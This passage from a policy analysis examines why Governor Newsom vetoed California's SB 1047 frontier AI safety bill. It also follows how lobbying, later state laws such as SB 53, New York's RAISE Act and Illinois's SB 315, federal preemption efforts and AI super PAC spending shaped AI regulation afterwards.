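On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in favour of the bill. Transformer quotes employees calling the bill's requirements "feasible and appropriate". They knew how their companies tested models, and most backed a bill that their current or former employer opposed or had not endorsed. Some stood to gain from the whistleblower protections. But they were a very small share of the companies' staff and could not speak for the companies.

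SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, wrote in support of the bill, as did two women's groups, Fund Her and the National Organization for Women. In late September more than 120 Hollywood figures, including Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda and J. J. Abrams, signed a statement urging Newsom to approve it. Several other unions supported the bill, and about 4,000 people called the governor's office. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) counted more than 100 organisations and companies behind the bill.

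The coalition was broad and unusually famous, but most of its members had little of their own at stake. The bill concentrated its costs on a few companies and spread its benefits over everyone, so a veto would not take away anything an actor or a women's group already had. Actors had a more immediate interest in stopping studios from copying their faces and voices, which SB 1047 did not address. Newsom signed separate bills that year to protect performers' digital likenesses (California Governor's Office, 2025), so he could give actors something they wanted and still veto SB 1047.

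The safety researchers behind SB 1047 had good access to its author, Wiener, but by September they needed access to the governor. Wiener had attended a series of San Francisco salons on the future of AI in 2023, according to a news report quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, helped write the bill.

The bill's opponents had hired people who knew Governor Newsom well. Andreessen Horowitz retained Jason Kinney, whose birthday dinner at the French Laundry Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. The American Prospect reported that Y Combinator also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, the first time it had formally lobbied in California. The investor Ron Conway also reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, according to a Transformer article that strongly condemned the veto. Conway was a major Democratic donor close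 to Newsom and Pelosi, and had stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

### What the lobbying filings show

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying California officials from July to September 2024, more than any other organisation and far above its previous quarterly record of $1.3 million. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) describes Google's spending that year as an effort to defeat both AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism.

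Very little of Google's lobbying money can have gone towards SB 1047. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) reports that Google gave $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association and $7 million to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Both groups ran advertisements against proposals to make technology platforms pay for news. That left about $950,000 for everything else, and Google reported lobbying on more than 30 bills. Wiener told LAist that Google's efforts against SB 1047 were "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online and outside the Capitol.

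The other known figures are much smaller:

| Organisation | Reported lobbying of California officials |
|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $918,000, July to September 2024 |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000, July to September 2024 |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 in 2024, its first year |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Less than $300,000 in 2024, since that was its record the following year |
| Anthropic | None before 2025 |

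These totals cover every issue an organisation lobbied on, so they don't show how much it spent on SB 1047. Adding the totals for companies and trade associations would also count some money twice, because both must report payments from one to the other, as CalMatters (2025) explains. Spending on lobbying California's government totalled $545 million in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025), so OpenAI's share was about 1/4,000 of it.

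Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed a "multi-million dollar campaign" by technology companies. The filings neither confirm nor rule this out. They suggest that the opponents' main advantage in Sacramento was their connections, since a lobbyist who can reach the governor directly does not have to cost much. Companies this wealthy could also influence a politician without spending anything, because he would know how much they could spend later.

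### What Newsom said was wrong with it

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill covered too little, because "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as large ones, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it covered too much, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules that took account of whether people used AI in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

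Newsom's main stated reason for the veto was that the bill's $100 million cost floor would have left out cheaper but dangerous models. He was right about that. Wiener had added the floor to reassure start-ups, so Newsom's objection was partly a result of an earlier concession to the bill's critics.

The objection about basic functions is weaker. The bill's duties fell on developers of large models, so a shop that used such a model to answer customers' questions would have had none. Rules about particular uses would also do little against deliberate misuse.

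Newsom's complaint about small models was nearly the reverse of the coalition's. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment", and founders feared that it would cover companies like theirs. Newsom mentioned innovation, but not open-source software, start-ups or developers' liability. He also said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role where national security was involved. OpenAI and Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo had made versions of the second argument. But he preferred to regulate uses of AI, which was close to what Andrew Ng and the R Street coalition had asked for.

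Newsom's earlier remarks had sounded more like the coalition's. In May he had warned against overregulating AI. In mid-September he discussed the bill on stage with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its annual conference. Improve the News' *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the remark that made the headline, "I can't solve for everything". He also spoke of the bill's possible "chilling effect".

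Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought this history showed that the veto message was a pretext. Newsom had worried about the bill's effect on small developers, and two weeks later he faulted it for leaving small models out. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill, and he quoted another critic's point that Newsom could have asked Wiener to widen the bill at any time. Mowshowitz found only one person, Ball, who took even part of the explanation at face value, and Ball was alarmed by it. Ball warned that regulating every use of AI could burden ordinary businesses far more than SB 1047 would have, citing a Newsom order that required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

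Newsom did sign other AI bills that September, 17 by his office's count and 18 according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which criticised the veto, listed three of them. One requires developers to disclose the data they use to train AI systems, another requires political committees to say when they have used AI in an advertisement, and the third requires an analysis of the risks of the state's own AI use. These laws fit his stated preference for dealing with specific, known risks, and they show he was willing to put some duties on developers.

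On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced a group to help develop "responsible guardrails" for generative AI (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Its leaders were Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, former California Supreme Court justice Tino Cuéllar, and Fei-Fei Li, the bill's best-known academic opponent. The group published its final report in June 2025.

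### Did the coalition cause the veto?

Lovely called the veto "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign", and the sequence of events fits this. While the bill was moving through the Legislature, its opponents hired lobbyists close to the governor and won public backing from members of his party. Newsom then vetoed the bill after both houses had passed it. But the same sequence would have occurred if he had disliked the bill from the start. His warning in May came before the start-up campaign and the letters from Congress, so neither can explain his first doubts. Lobbying by trade associations might explain them, because it began in February.

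Newsom's ties to the industry may also help explain the veto. He had been mayor of San Francisco, and in August 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the Assembly, he signed a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia to train students and workers in AI. If he saw AI companies as a source of jobs and tax revenue, he might have vetoed the bill even without being lobbied. But he should then have been reluctant to regulate these companies in general, and he signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month of the veto. His ties explain the decision better if he distinguished between modest rules and a bill that the industry regarded as a serious threat.

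Transformer and Mowshowitz suggested that Newsom was thinking about running for president. If so, public opinion gave him no obvious reason to veto the bill, since YouGov had found that 90 per cent of Democrats nationwide, and most Republicans, wanted him to sign it. He could still have vetoed it to please donors or to gain a reputation for being good for business. This explanation is very hard to test, because people can say that almost any decision by a prominent governor serves his ambitions.

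Newsom may also have believed that SB 1047 was a bad bill. The best test of his stated reason is SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. That law also covers frontier models, and its full duties apply only to developers with large revenues, so it has much the same gap he had criticised in SB 1047. Yet he said that it "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive (California Governor's Office, 2025). He could have changed his mind after reading his experts' report. More likely, the limit to large developers was never decisive, and he objected more to what SB 1047 would have required of them. That would still be a disagreement on the merits, but not the one he emphasised in his veto message.

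It is also hard to tell whether the coalition pressured Newsom or persuaded him. Li may have convinced him that the bill would hurt research, or he may already have had doubts, which Pelosi's statement and the letter from eight House Democrats made safer to act on. In either case, the coalition would have contributed to the veto without forcing it.

Drafts of Newsom's veto message, staff recommendations and a calendar of his meetings might show whether he had planned to sign the bill until a particular donor or lobbyist intervened, or had decided against it before the campaign began. It would also help to know whether his staff ever told Wiener which changes would win a signature. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to conclude that the coalition made the veto easier and probably more likely, but not that Newsom would have signed the bill without the coalition's opposition.

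## Would any frontier safety law have met the same opposition?

California, New York and Illinois all enacted safety laws for frontier AI developers within two years of Newsom's veto. The three laws use SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations and aim to prevent similar catastrophes. Each had the support of at least one large developer. Opposition to any regulation of frontier models therefore can't fully explain what happened in 2024. But the later laws required much less of developers, and AI politics had changed by the time they passed. Either difference could explain why they passed more easily.

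### How the veto led to SB 53

The expert group that Newsom announced on the day of the veto published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish how they manage risks and outsiders can check what they publish. It recommended whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harmful incidents that occur after a model's release, but it did not argue for or against any bill.

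They also took a position on how much evidence a law needs, the question that had divided academics in 2024. They counted modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as past harms. Legislators could therefore act before a disaster, though the group mostly recommended measures that would produce better evidence for later rules.

People from both sides of the earlier fight worked on the report. Fei-Fei Li was one of its three leaders, and Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the petition for a veto, was a senior adviser. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it.

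Wiener based the main duties in SB 53 on the report. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A developer with a weak framework could comply by publishing and following it.

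Legislators narrowed SB 53 further in September 2025 to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covered. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

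Two of these choices went against the experts' advice. The report had recommended third-party evaluation and cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek could build influential and possibly risky models. The final law applied the report but also compromised with the law's opponents.

### What the later laws left out

The table compares SB 1047's final text with California's SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the table describes the much-altered version she signed in March 2026.

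| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2026 text) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or of heavily fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | As SB 53, but academic research at New York universities is exempt | As SB 53 |
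| Duties before release | Safety protocol before training, tests, reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Published framework, and a report on each new model | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with the framework due from 2028 |
| Liability | Attorney General can seek damages, including punitive damages | No new liability for harm | Fines only, and no private lawsuits under the act | Fines only, and no private lawsuits under the act |
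| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | None | None | None |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a developer | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Open models | Original developer must guard against harm from others' modifications | No rule on others' modifications | No such rule, and a developer can argue that someone else caused the harm | No rule on others' modifications |

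SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough. The later laws mostly hold developers to their own published promises, and their fines are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, just below the threshold for the full duties, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

SB 1047's incident rules would have covered more events than the similar-looking rules in later laws. The bill would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under the later laws, they must report a theft only if it results in death or injury. This may be why Anthropic, which in 2024 had asked for 15 days to report incidents, could support laws in New York and Illinois that allow 72 hours.

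Small developers have much less to fear from the later laws, because fines for breaking the main rules apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. Yet these laws are not always clearer than SB 1047 about who must comply. In New York and Illinois, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Someone could read this as covering a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a published frontier model, whereas SB 1047's final text plainly did not cover such a start-up. But even if the later laws did cover it, the start-up would only have to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and file a basic report with details such as a contact address and the model's intended uses. Its founders therefore have less reason to worry about unclear coverage.

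### Who returned to oppose SB 53?

In September 2025, nine organisations, all representing businesses, were registered against SB 53, compared with 21 against SB 1047 in June 2024. Five opposed the bill outright: the Business Software Association, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The other four would have accepted it with changes: CalChamber, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Insights Association and TechNet. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

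CalChamber, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, softened its position in 2025. It thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and, with CCIA and TechNet, listed its remaining demands. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53 Senate Third Reading* (2025), the groups wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, better protection for trade secrets, and a clear statement that a developer's duties did not extend to models that others had substantially modified. They also complained that SB 53 ignored small developers, whose models could be just as dangerous, although much of the 2024 campaign had been about protecting small companies from regulation.

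In 2024, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed the R Street coalition's letter, which objected to regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. SB 53 still regulates developers, so the two groups' continued opposition was consistent with that objection. The letter's other six signers, including Engine and Context Fund, did not register opposition to SB 53.

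The votes below come from the California Legislature for SB 53, AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) for New York, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) for Illinois.

| Law | Notable supporters | Notable opponents or critics | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Bengio, Hinton, SAG-AFTRA | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Mozilla, eight House Democrats | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 on the final text |
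| SB 53 | Anthropic, the University of California, unions | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and CalChamber unless amended | Senate 37–0 on an early text, Assembly privacy committee 12–1 on the September text |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI, Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz, through a political group | Senate 58–1 on the 2026 amendments |
| SB 315 | OpenAI, Anthropic | CCIA, five Republican senators | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 |

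The Senate's 37–0 vote on SB 53 overstates support for the finished bill, because senators voted before Wiener added the main duties on developers. The Assembly committee votes are a better guide. Committees approved SB 53 by 12–0, 10–0, 11–1 and 12–1, and had approved SB 1047 by 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3.

The votes of Diane Dixon and Jacqui Irwin show the change more clearly, though they are only two legislators. Both voted against SB 1047 on the Assembly floor, then voted twice in the privacy committee for SB 53, its successor by the same author, including once on the September text.

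The opposition to SB 1047 was unusual because it included open-source developers, start-up investors, academics and members of Congress. None of these four groups registered against SB 53, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, since individuals and companies often oppose bills without registering.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had objected mainly to being held responsible for other people's versions of a model, and open-source developers more generally had objected to the shutdown requirement. SB 53 contains neither provision, so these groups' absence from the opposition to it is consistent with the idea that those provisions caused their opposition to SB 1047. They may also have had less to lose by 2025. DeepSeek had shown that powerful open models could come from outside California's large companies, so Meta's decisions about Llama mattered less.

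SB 53 also removed the founders' main grievances. It has no perjury certificate, and its full duties depend on a revenue test. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, quotes several start-up founders in support, including Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, who said the bill would provide evidence for future policy. Because such press releases select supporters, it shows only that some founders liked the bill. But Y Combinator, which had organised founders against SB 1047, is not among SB 53's registered opponents.

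Andreessen Horowitz is also absent from the list, but it had not accepted state regulation in general. According to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the firm backed a political group that announced plans to campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. Its continued hostility fits Midha's view that developers should have no liability for their models and suggests that better drafting would not have won the firm over.

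In academia, the University of California registered in support of SB 53, and Clark Barrett, who co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety, called it "a positive step". The university also stood to gain from the bill, which would place CalCompute there if possible. SB 53 does not exempt universities, and a wealthy private one could exceed the revenue threshold if it ever trained a large enough model. Li had warned in 2024 that universities might one day have to comply. The University of California's support suggests this possibility mattered less once compliance meant publishing documents.

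The California Democrats in Congress had the most obvious reason to change their position that was unrelated to SB 53's wording. In 2024 Representative Lofgren could argue that Congress and a Democratic administration were developing their own approach. By 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Republicans were trying to override state laws. These Democrats would have found it awkward to defend California's right to regulate AI while asking the state not to do so.

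### Why large developers changed sides

Anthropic had told legislators in 2024 which provisions it disliked, and SB 53 closely resembles the bill it had asked for. Under SB 53, developers decide what goes into their frameworks, and the state can fine large developers that fail to publish a framework, break it or make false statements about it. The bill gives developers 15 days to report incidents and drops SB 1047's identity checks on cloud customers and its open-ended category of "grave" harms. In its letter of support, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic welcomed disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

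SB 53 left out the part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal that would have made a developer share liability if its poor safety protocol contributed to a catastrophe. This was meant to discourage developers from writing empty protocols, and SB 53 replaces it only with publicity and modest fines. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is good evidence that a bill's design matters, but it also shows how much of the original bill Wiener gave up.

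OpenAI argued in 2024 that the federal government should handle frontier safety. It took no registered position on SB 53 but later supported the laws in New York and Illinois. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that the company was open to a coordinated approach by states, Capitol News Illinois reported.

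The design of the later laws may have helped win OpenAI's support. SB 53 lets a state office accept a federal rule in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict. New York's law does this for incident reports, and Illinois's extends it further but requires the federal rule to include comparable audits. These clauses largely meet the complaint that companies would have to satisfy many governments at once. OpenAI may also have given up waiting for Congress, or decided that laws based on California's would cost it little extra. It was willing to support a state law on frontier safety, so its argument for leaving the subject to the federal government had not been absolute.

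Less is known about Meta. It had the most to gain when SB 53 dropped responsibility for modified models, and it did not register against the bill. But large companies can leave lobbying to their trade associations. For instance, CCIA, which Google helped fund in 2024, was among the groups demanding changes to SB 53.

### What else had changed by 2025?

By the time of SB 53, more developers had adopted their own safety policies. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did, and New York's legislators wrote a similar statement into the RAISE Act. A disclosure law adds little work for companies that already disclose. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies before the final votes on SB 1047, so this change hardly weakens the comparison for them. It matters more for Meta, which published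 its policy only in February 2025. It doesn't apply to start-ups and open-source groups, which had no frontier models to write such policies for.

The expert report is a more serious complication. It let SB 1047's academic critics help shape the state's approach, and it gave Newsom a reason to sign SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. Without the report, an identical SB 53 might have met more resistance from universities and perhaps another veto. But CalChamber and its allies also used the report against SB 53, quoting its warning about company thresholds.

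Models had also become more capable. Wiener's office quotes the report's finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even between March and June 2025. This may have changed the minds of some people who had thought the dangers were imaginary. But better models also made AI companies more valuable, which gave their investors more to protect, so progress could have increased opposition as easily as reduced it.

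The federal threat to state laws affects the comparison most for Democrats in Congress. It also makes the industry's behaviour harder to interpret, because a company that expected the federal government to override state laws had less reason to fight each one. Some of the opposition missing from Sacramento may have moved to Washington.

### New York's first version

New York's RAISE Act allows a comparison with SB 53 in the same year. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the act originally covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing, the same two tests as in SB 1047. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), developers had to write a safety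 protocol before release, keep detailed records of their tests and prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentages would have produced for a $100 million model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Critics had said much the same about SB 1047. The amendments replaced most of the text with California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also postponed the start from March 2026 to January 2027, so the original's stricter duties never applied.

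Stronger models, company safety policies and the federal threat were present in both California and New York in 2025. Newsom signed a disclosure law, while Hochul insisted on weakening a bill with broader safety duties. This suggests that the duties in SB 1047 would still have met opposition a year later.

The comparison is an imperfect test, because New York had a different governor, Hochul, who could copy a law that California had already enacted. Companies would find it easier to comply with matching laws, whatever they thought of RAISE's original duties. Federal pressure had also increased, since Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws eight days before she signed. New York's legislature had passed the stricter version, so broader duties were not politically impossible in 2025.

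### The return of audits

Outside audits were probably not a main cause of the opposition to SB 1047, because Illinois passed an audit requirement without a similar fight. Its SB 315 requires annual audits of large developers from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the House passed it unanimously, and Governor J. B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

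Under SB 1047, auditors would have followed state regulations in checking whether developers met their duties, including the duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic had worried that officials could use those regulations to prescribe safety measures indirectly. In Illinois, auditors will instead check whether a developer has substantially complied with the disclosure rules and its own framework. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

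Trade groups still resisted. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, CCIA argued that no credible system of independent auditors existed yet and that even 18 months was a tight schedule for creating one. In California, legislators had dropped audits and other provisions from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. The objection about auditors is partly practical, because an audit requirement can't work without qualified auditors, but they are unlikely to appear unless somebody has to hire them.

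AB 1405, a California bill by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addresses the supply of auditors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, auditors would have to enrol with the state, pay a fee and describe their methods before doing any AI audit that state law requires. The bill would not itself require developers to have an audit. Under another California proposal, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, developers could choose to have approved private organisations check their systems. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists a New York bill from May 2026 on third-party verification of developers' compliance.

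These proposals suggest that audits are more acceptable when they are voluntary or when they check a company's own promises. Liability has remained more difficult. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Disclosure would have replaced part of a developer's legal responsibility, whereas SB 1047 would have held developers responsible for both their plans and their precautions.

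### Colorado and the alternative of regulating uses

Newsom and Andrew Ng wanted legislators to regulate uses of AI instead of large models. Colorado had already done this in May 2024, when it enacted a law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people's jobs, housing, health care and education. The law imposed duties on both the companies that developed these systems and the businesses that used them.

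Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators could not agree on revisions during the regular 2025 session, and in a special session they only postponed the law until June 2026. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid doing business in the state because of the law's requirements.

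Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the law in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case. In April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Compliance Hub's *Colorado SB189 Passed AI Act Repealed* (2026). Legislators passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that the 2024 law will never take effect.

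The new law removes much of what businesses disliked. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that companies no longer need impact assessments or risk-management programmes. Under the old law, one company could have had to pay for all the harm several had caused together. Each will now pay for its share of the fault. Developers will be liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

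Colorado's experience is close to standard self-undermining feedback, since opponents undid a law the legislature had already enacted. But nobody had yet paid to comply with it, so opponents were organising against costs they expected, as they did with SB 1047. The long delay before the law took effect gave them several chances to change it before any consumers had benefited from it and had a reason to defend it. The governor's early doubts and the federal lawsuit also mattered, so the reversal was not entirely a reaction to the law's design.

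Regulating uses of AI would also have met opposition in California. It would probably have replaced some of SB 1047's opponents with employers, lenders and hospitals, which use AI to make decisions but will never train a frontier model.

Colorado's replacement law still covers AI used in consequential decisions and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In mid-2026, LawFuel reported that enforcement depended on rules the state's attorney general had yet to write, and that a federal challenge to the law remained possible.

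## Did the opposition outlast the bill?

Newsom's veto ended SB 1047, but some of the bill's opponents spent far more on politics in 2026 than in 2024. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to a group that campaigned for light regulation. In 2024 their firm had spent less than $300,000 on lobbying in California.

Investors' entry into politics counts as feedback from SB 1047 only if the bill helped motivate it. AI companies became much more valuable after 2024, so their investors would have had reasons to enter politics even without the bill. Evidence of a link has to come from the people involved, the arguments they used or the targets they chose.

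### The attempt to stop states regulating AI

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The moratorium would have affected rules on deepfakes and hiring software as well as frontier models.

One advocate of the moratorium, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, was clearly connected to the fight over SB 1047. He proposed a "learning period" moratorium on new AI rules in May 2024, the month the California Senate passed the bill. R Street published the coalition letter against SB 1047 that August, and Thierer argued for a moratorium before a House subcommittee in May 2025. OpenAI, which had told Wiener to leave frontier safety to the federal government, asked the White House in March 2025 for a national framework that would override state laws.

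The arguments therefore carried over, but SB 1047 probably didn't produce them. Thierer made his proposal before the start-up campaign began, when legislators across the country were considering hundreds of AI bills. Companies that operate nationally usually prefer one set of rules to fifty, so they would have complained about a patchwork of state laws even without SB 1047.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium so that states regulating AI would lose some federal broadband money. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Many Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties also objected, often because they feared losing laws that protect children and consumers.

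The coalition against the moratorium had the same advantage as the one against SB 1047, because its members only had to agree on what they wanted to stop. The vote on the moratorium was therefore a poor measure of support for frontier safety laws. Republican leaders tried again to pass a moratorium late in 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with those laws could lose some of their broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

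The order cited Colorado's law on AI in important decisions as its example of what was wrong with state regulation, so it is weak evidence of feedback from SB 1047. It also did not stop New York and Illinois from enacting frontier safety laws.

### Who paid for the super PACs

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that the network had amassed $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation.

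The table lists the main networks and their largest known donors. The figures for Leading the Future come from federal filings that Sataua (2026) reviewed for Fortune in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

| Network | What it wants | Known donors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million |
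| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Meta's groups | State legislators friendly to AI development | Meta, $20 million to a California group and $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project |

Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The filings are incomplete on the other side too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

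The super PAC Leading the Future drew on some of the same people as the campaign against SB 1047. Its early backers included Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm had led the investors' campaign, and Ron Conway, the Democratic donor who reportedly lobbied hard for a veto. But Brockman's company had entered the 2024 fight late and on different grounds, and the academics and open-source groups that had opposed the bill were not among the large donors.

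The network's organisers came from elsewhere. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, had worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections and had Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) also says AI donors are following the cryptocurrency industry's example. The centre, which campaigns for stricter election-finance rules, counts more than $180 million from AI companies and prominent individuals ahead of the 2026 elections, including money from Anthropic. It says the industry began spending heavily in late 2024, when companies started giving to Trump's incoming administration.

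That was soon after Newsom's veto, but it was also just after a presidential election, which is a much simpler explanation for the timing. Horowitz had announced in December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, that his firm would start backing candidates according to their views on technology. The bill may have persuaded the firm to spend more on AI, but it can't explain why the firm entered electoral politics.

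Meta's case is similar. It had opposed SB 1047, and it started its California political group in August 2025, while the Legislature was considering SB 53. But Meta also faced state bills on social media and children's use of chatbots, so we can't tell from the donations how much SB 1047, which had been vetoed, mattered. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) found that groups on both sides of the regulation debate were spending on state races by August 2026.

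### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks' most expensive fight is more closely linked to SB 1047. Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, sponsored the RAISE Act, and the version that passed the legislature in 2025 closely resembled SB 1047. When he ran for Congress in the state's 12th District, Leading the Future made him its first target.

According to Sataua, it spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the election cycle. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

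If the investors wanted to punish the author of a bill like SB 1047, they got what they wanted when he lost his race for Congress, but they may not have caused his defeat. He had almost twice as much AI money on his side as against him. The district did not choose an opponent of regulation, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

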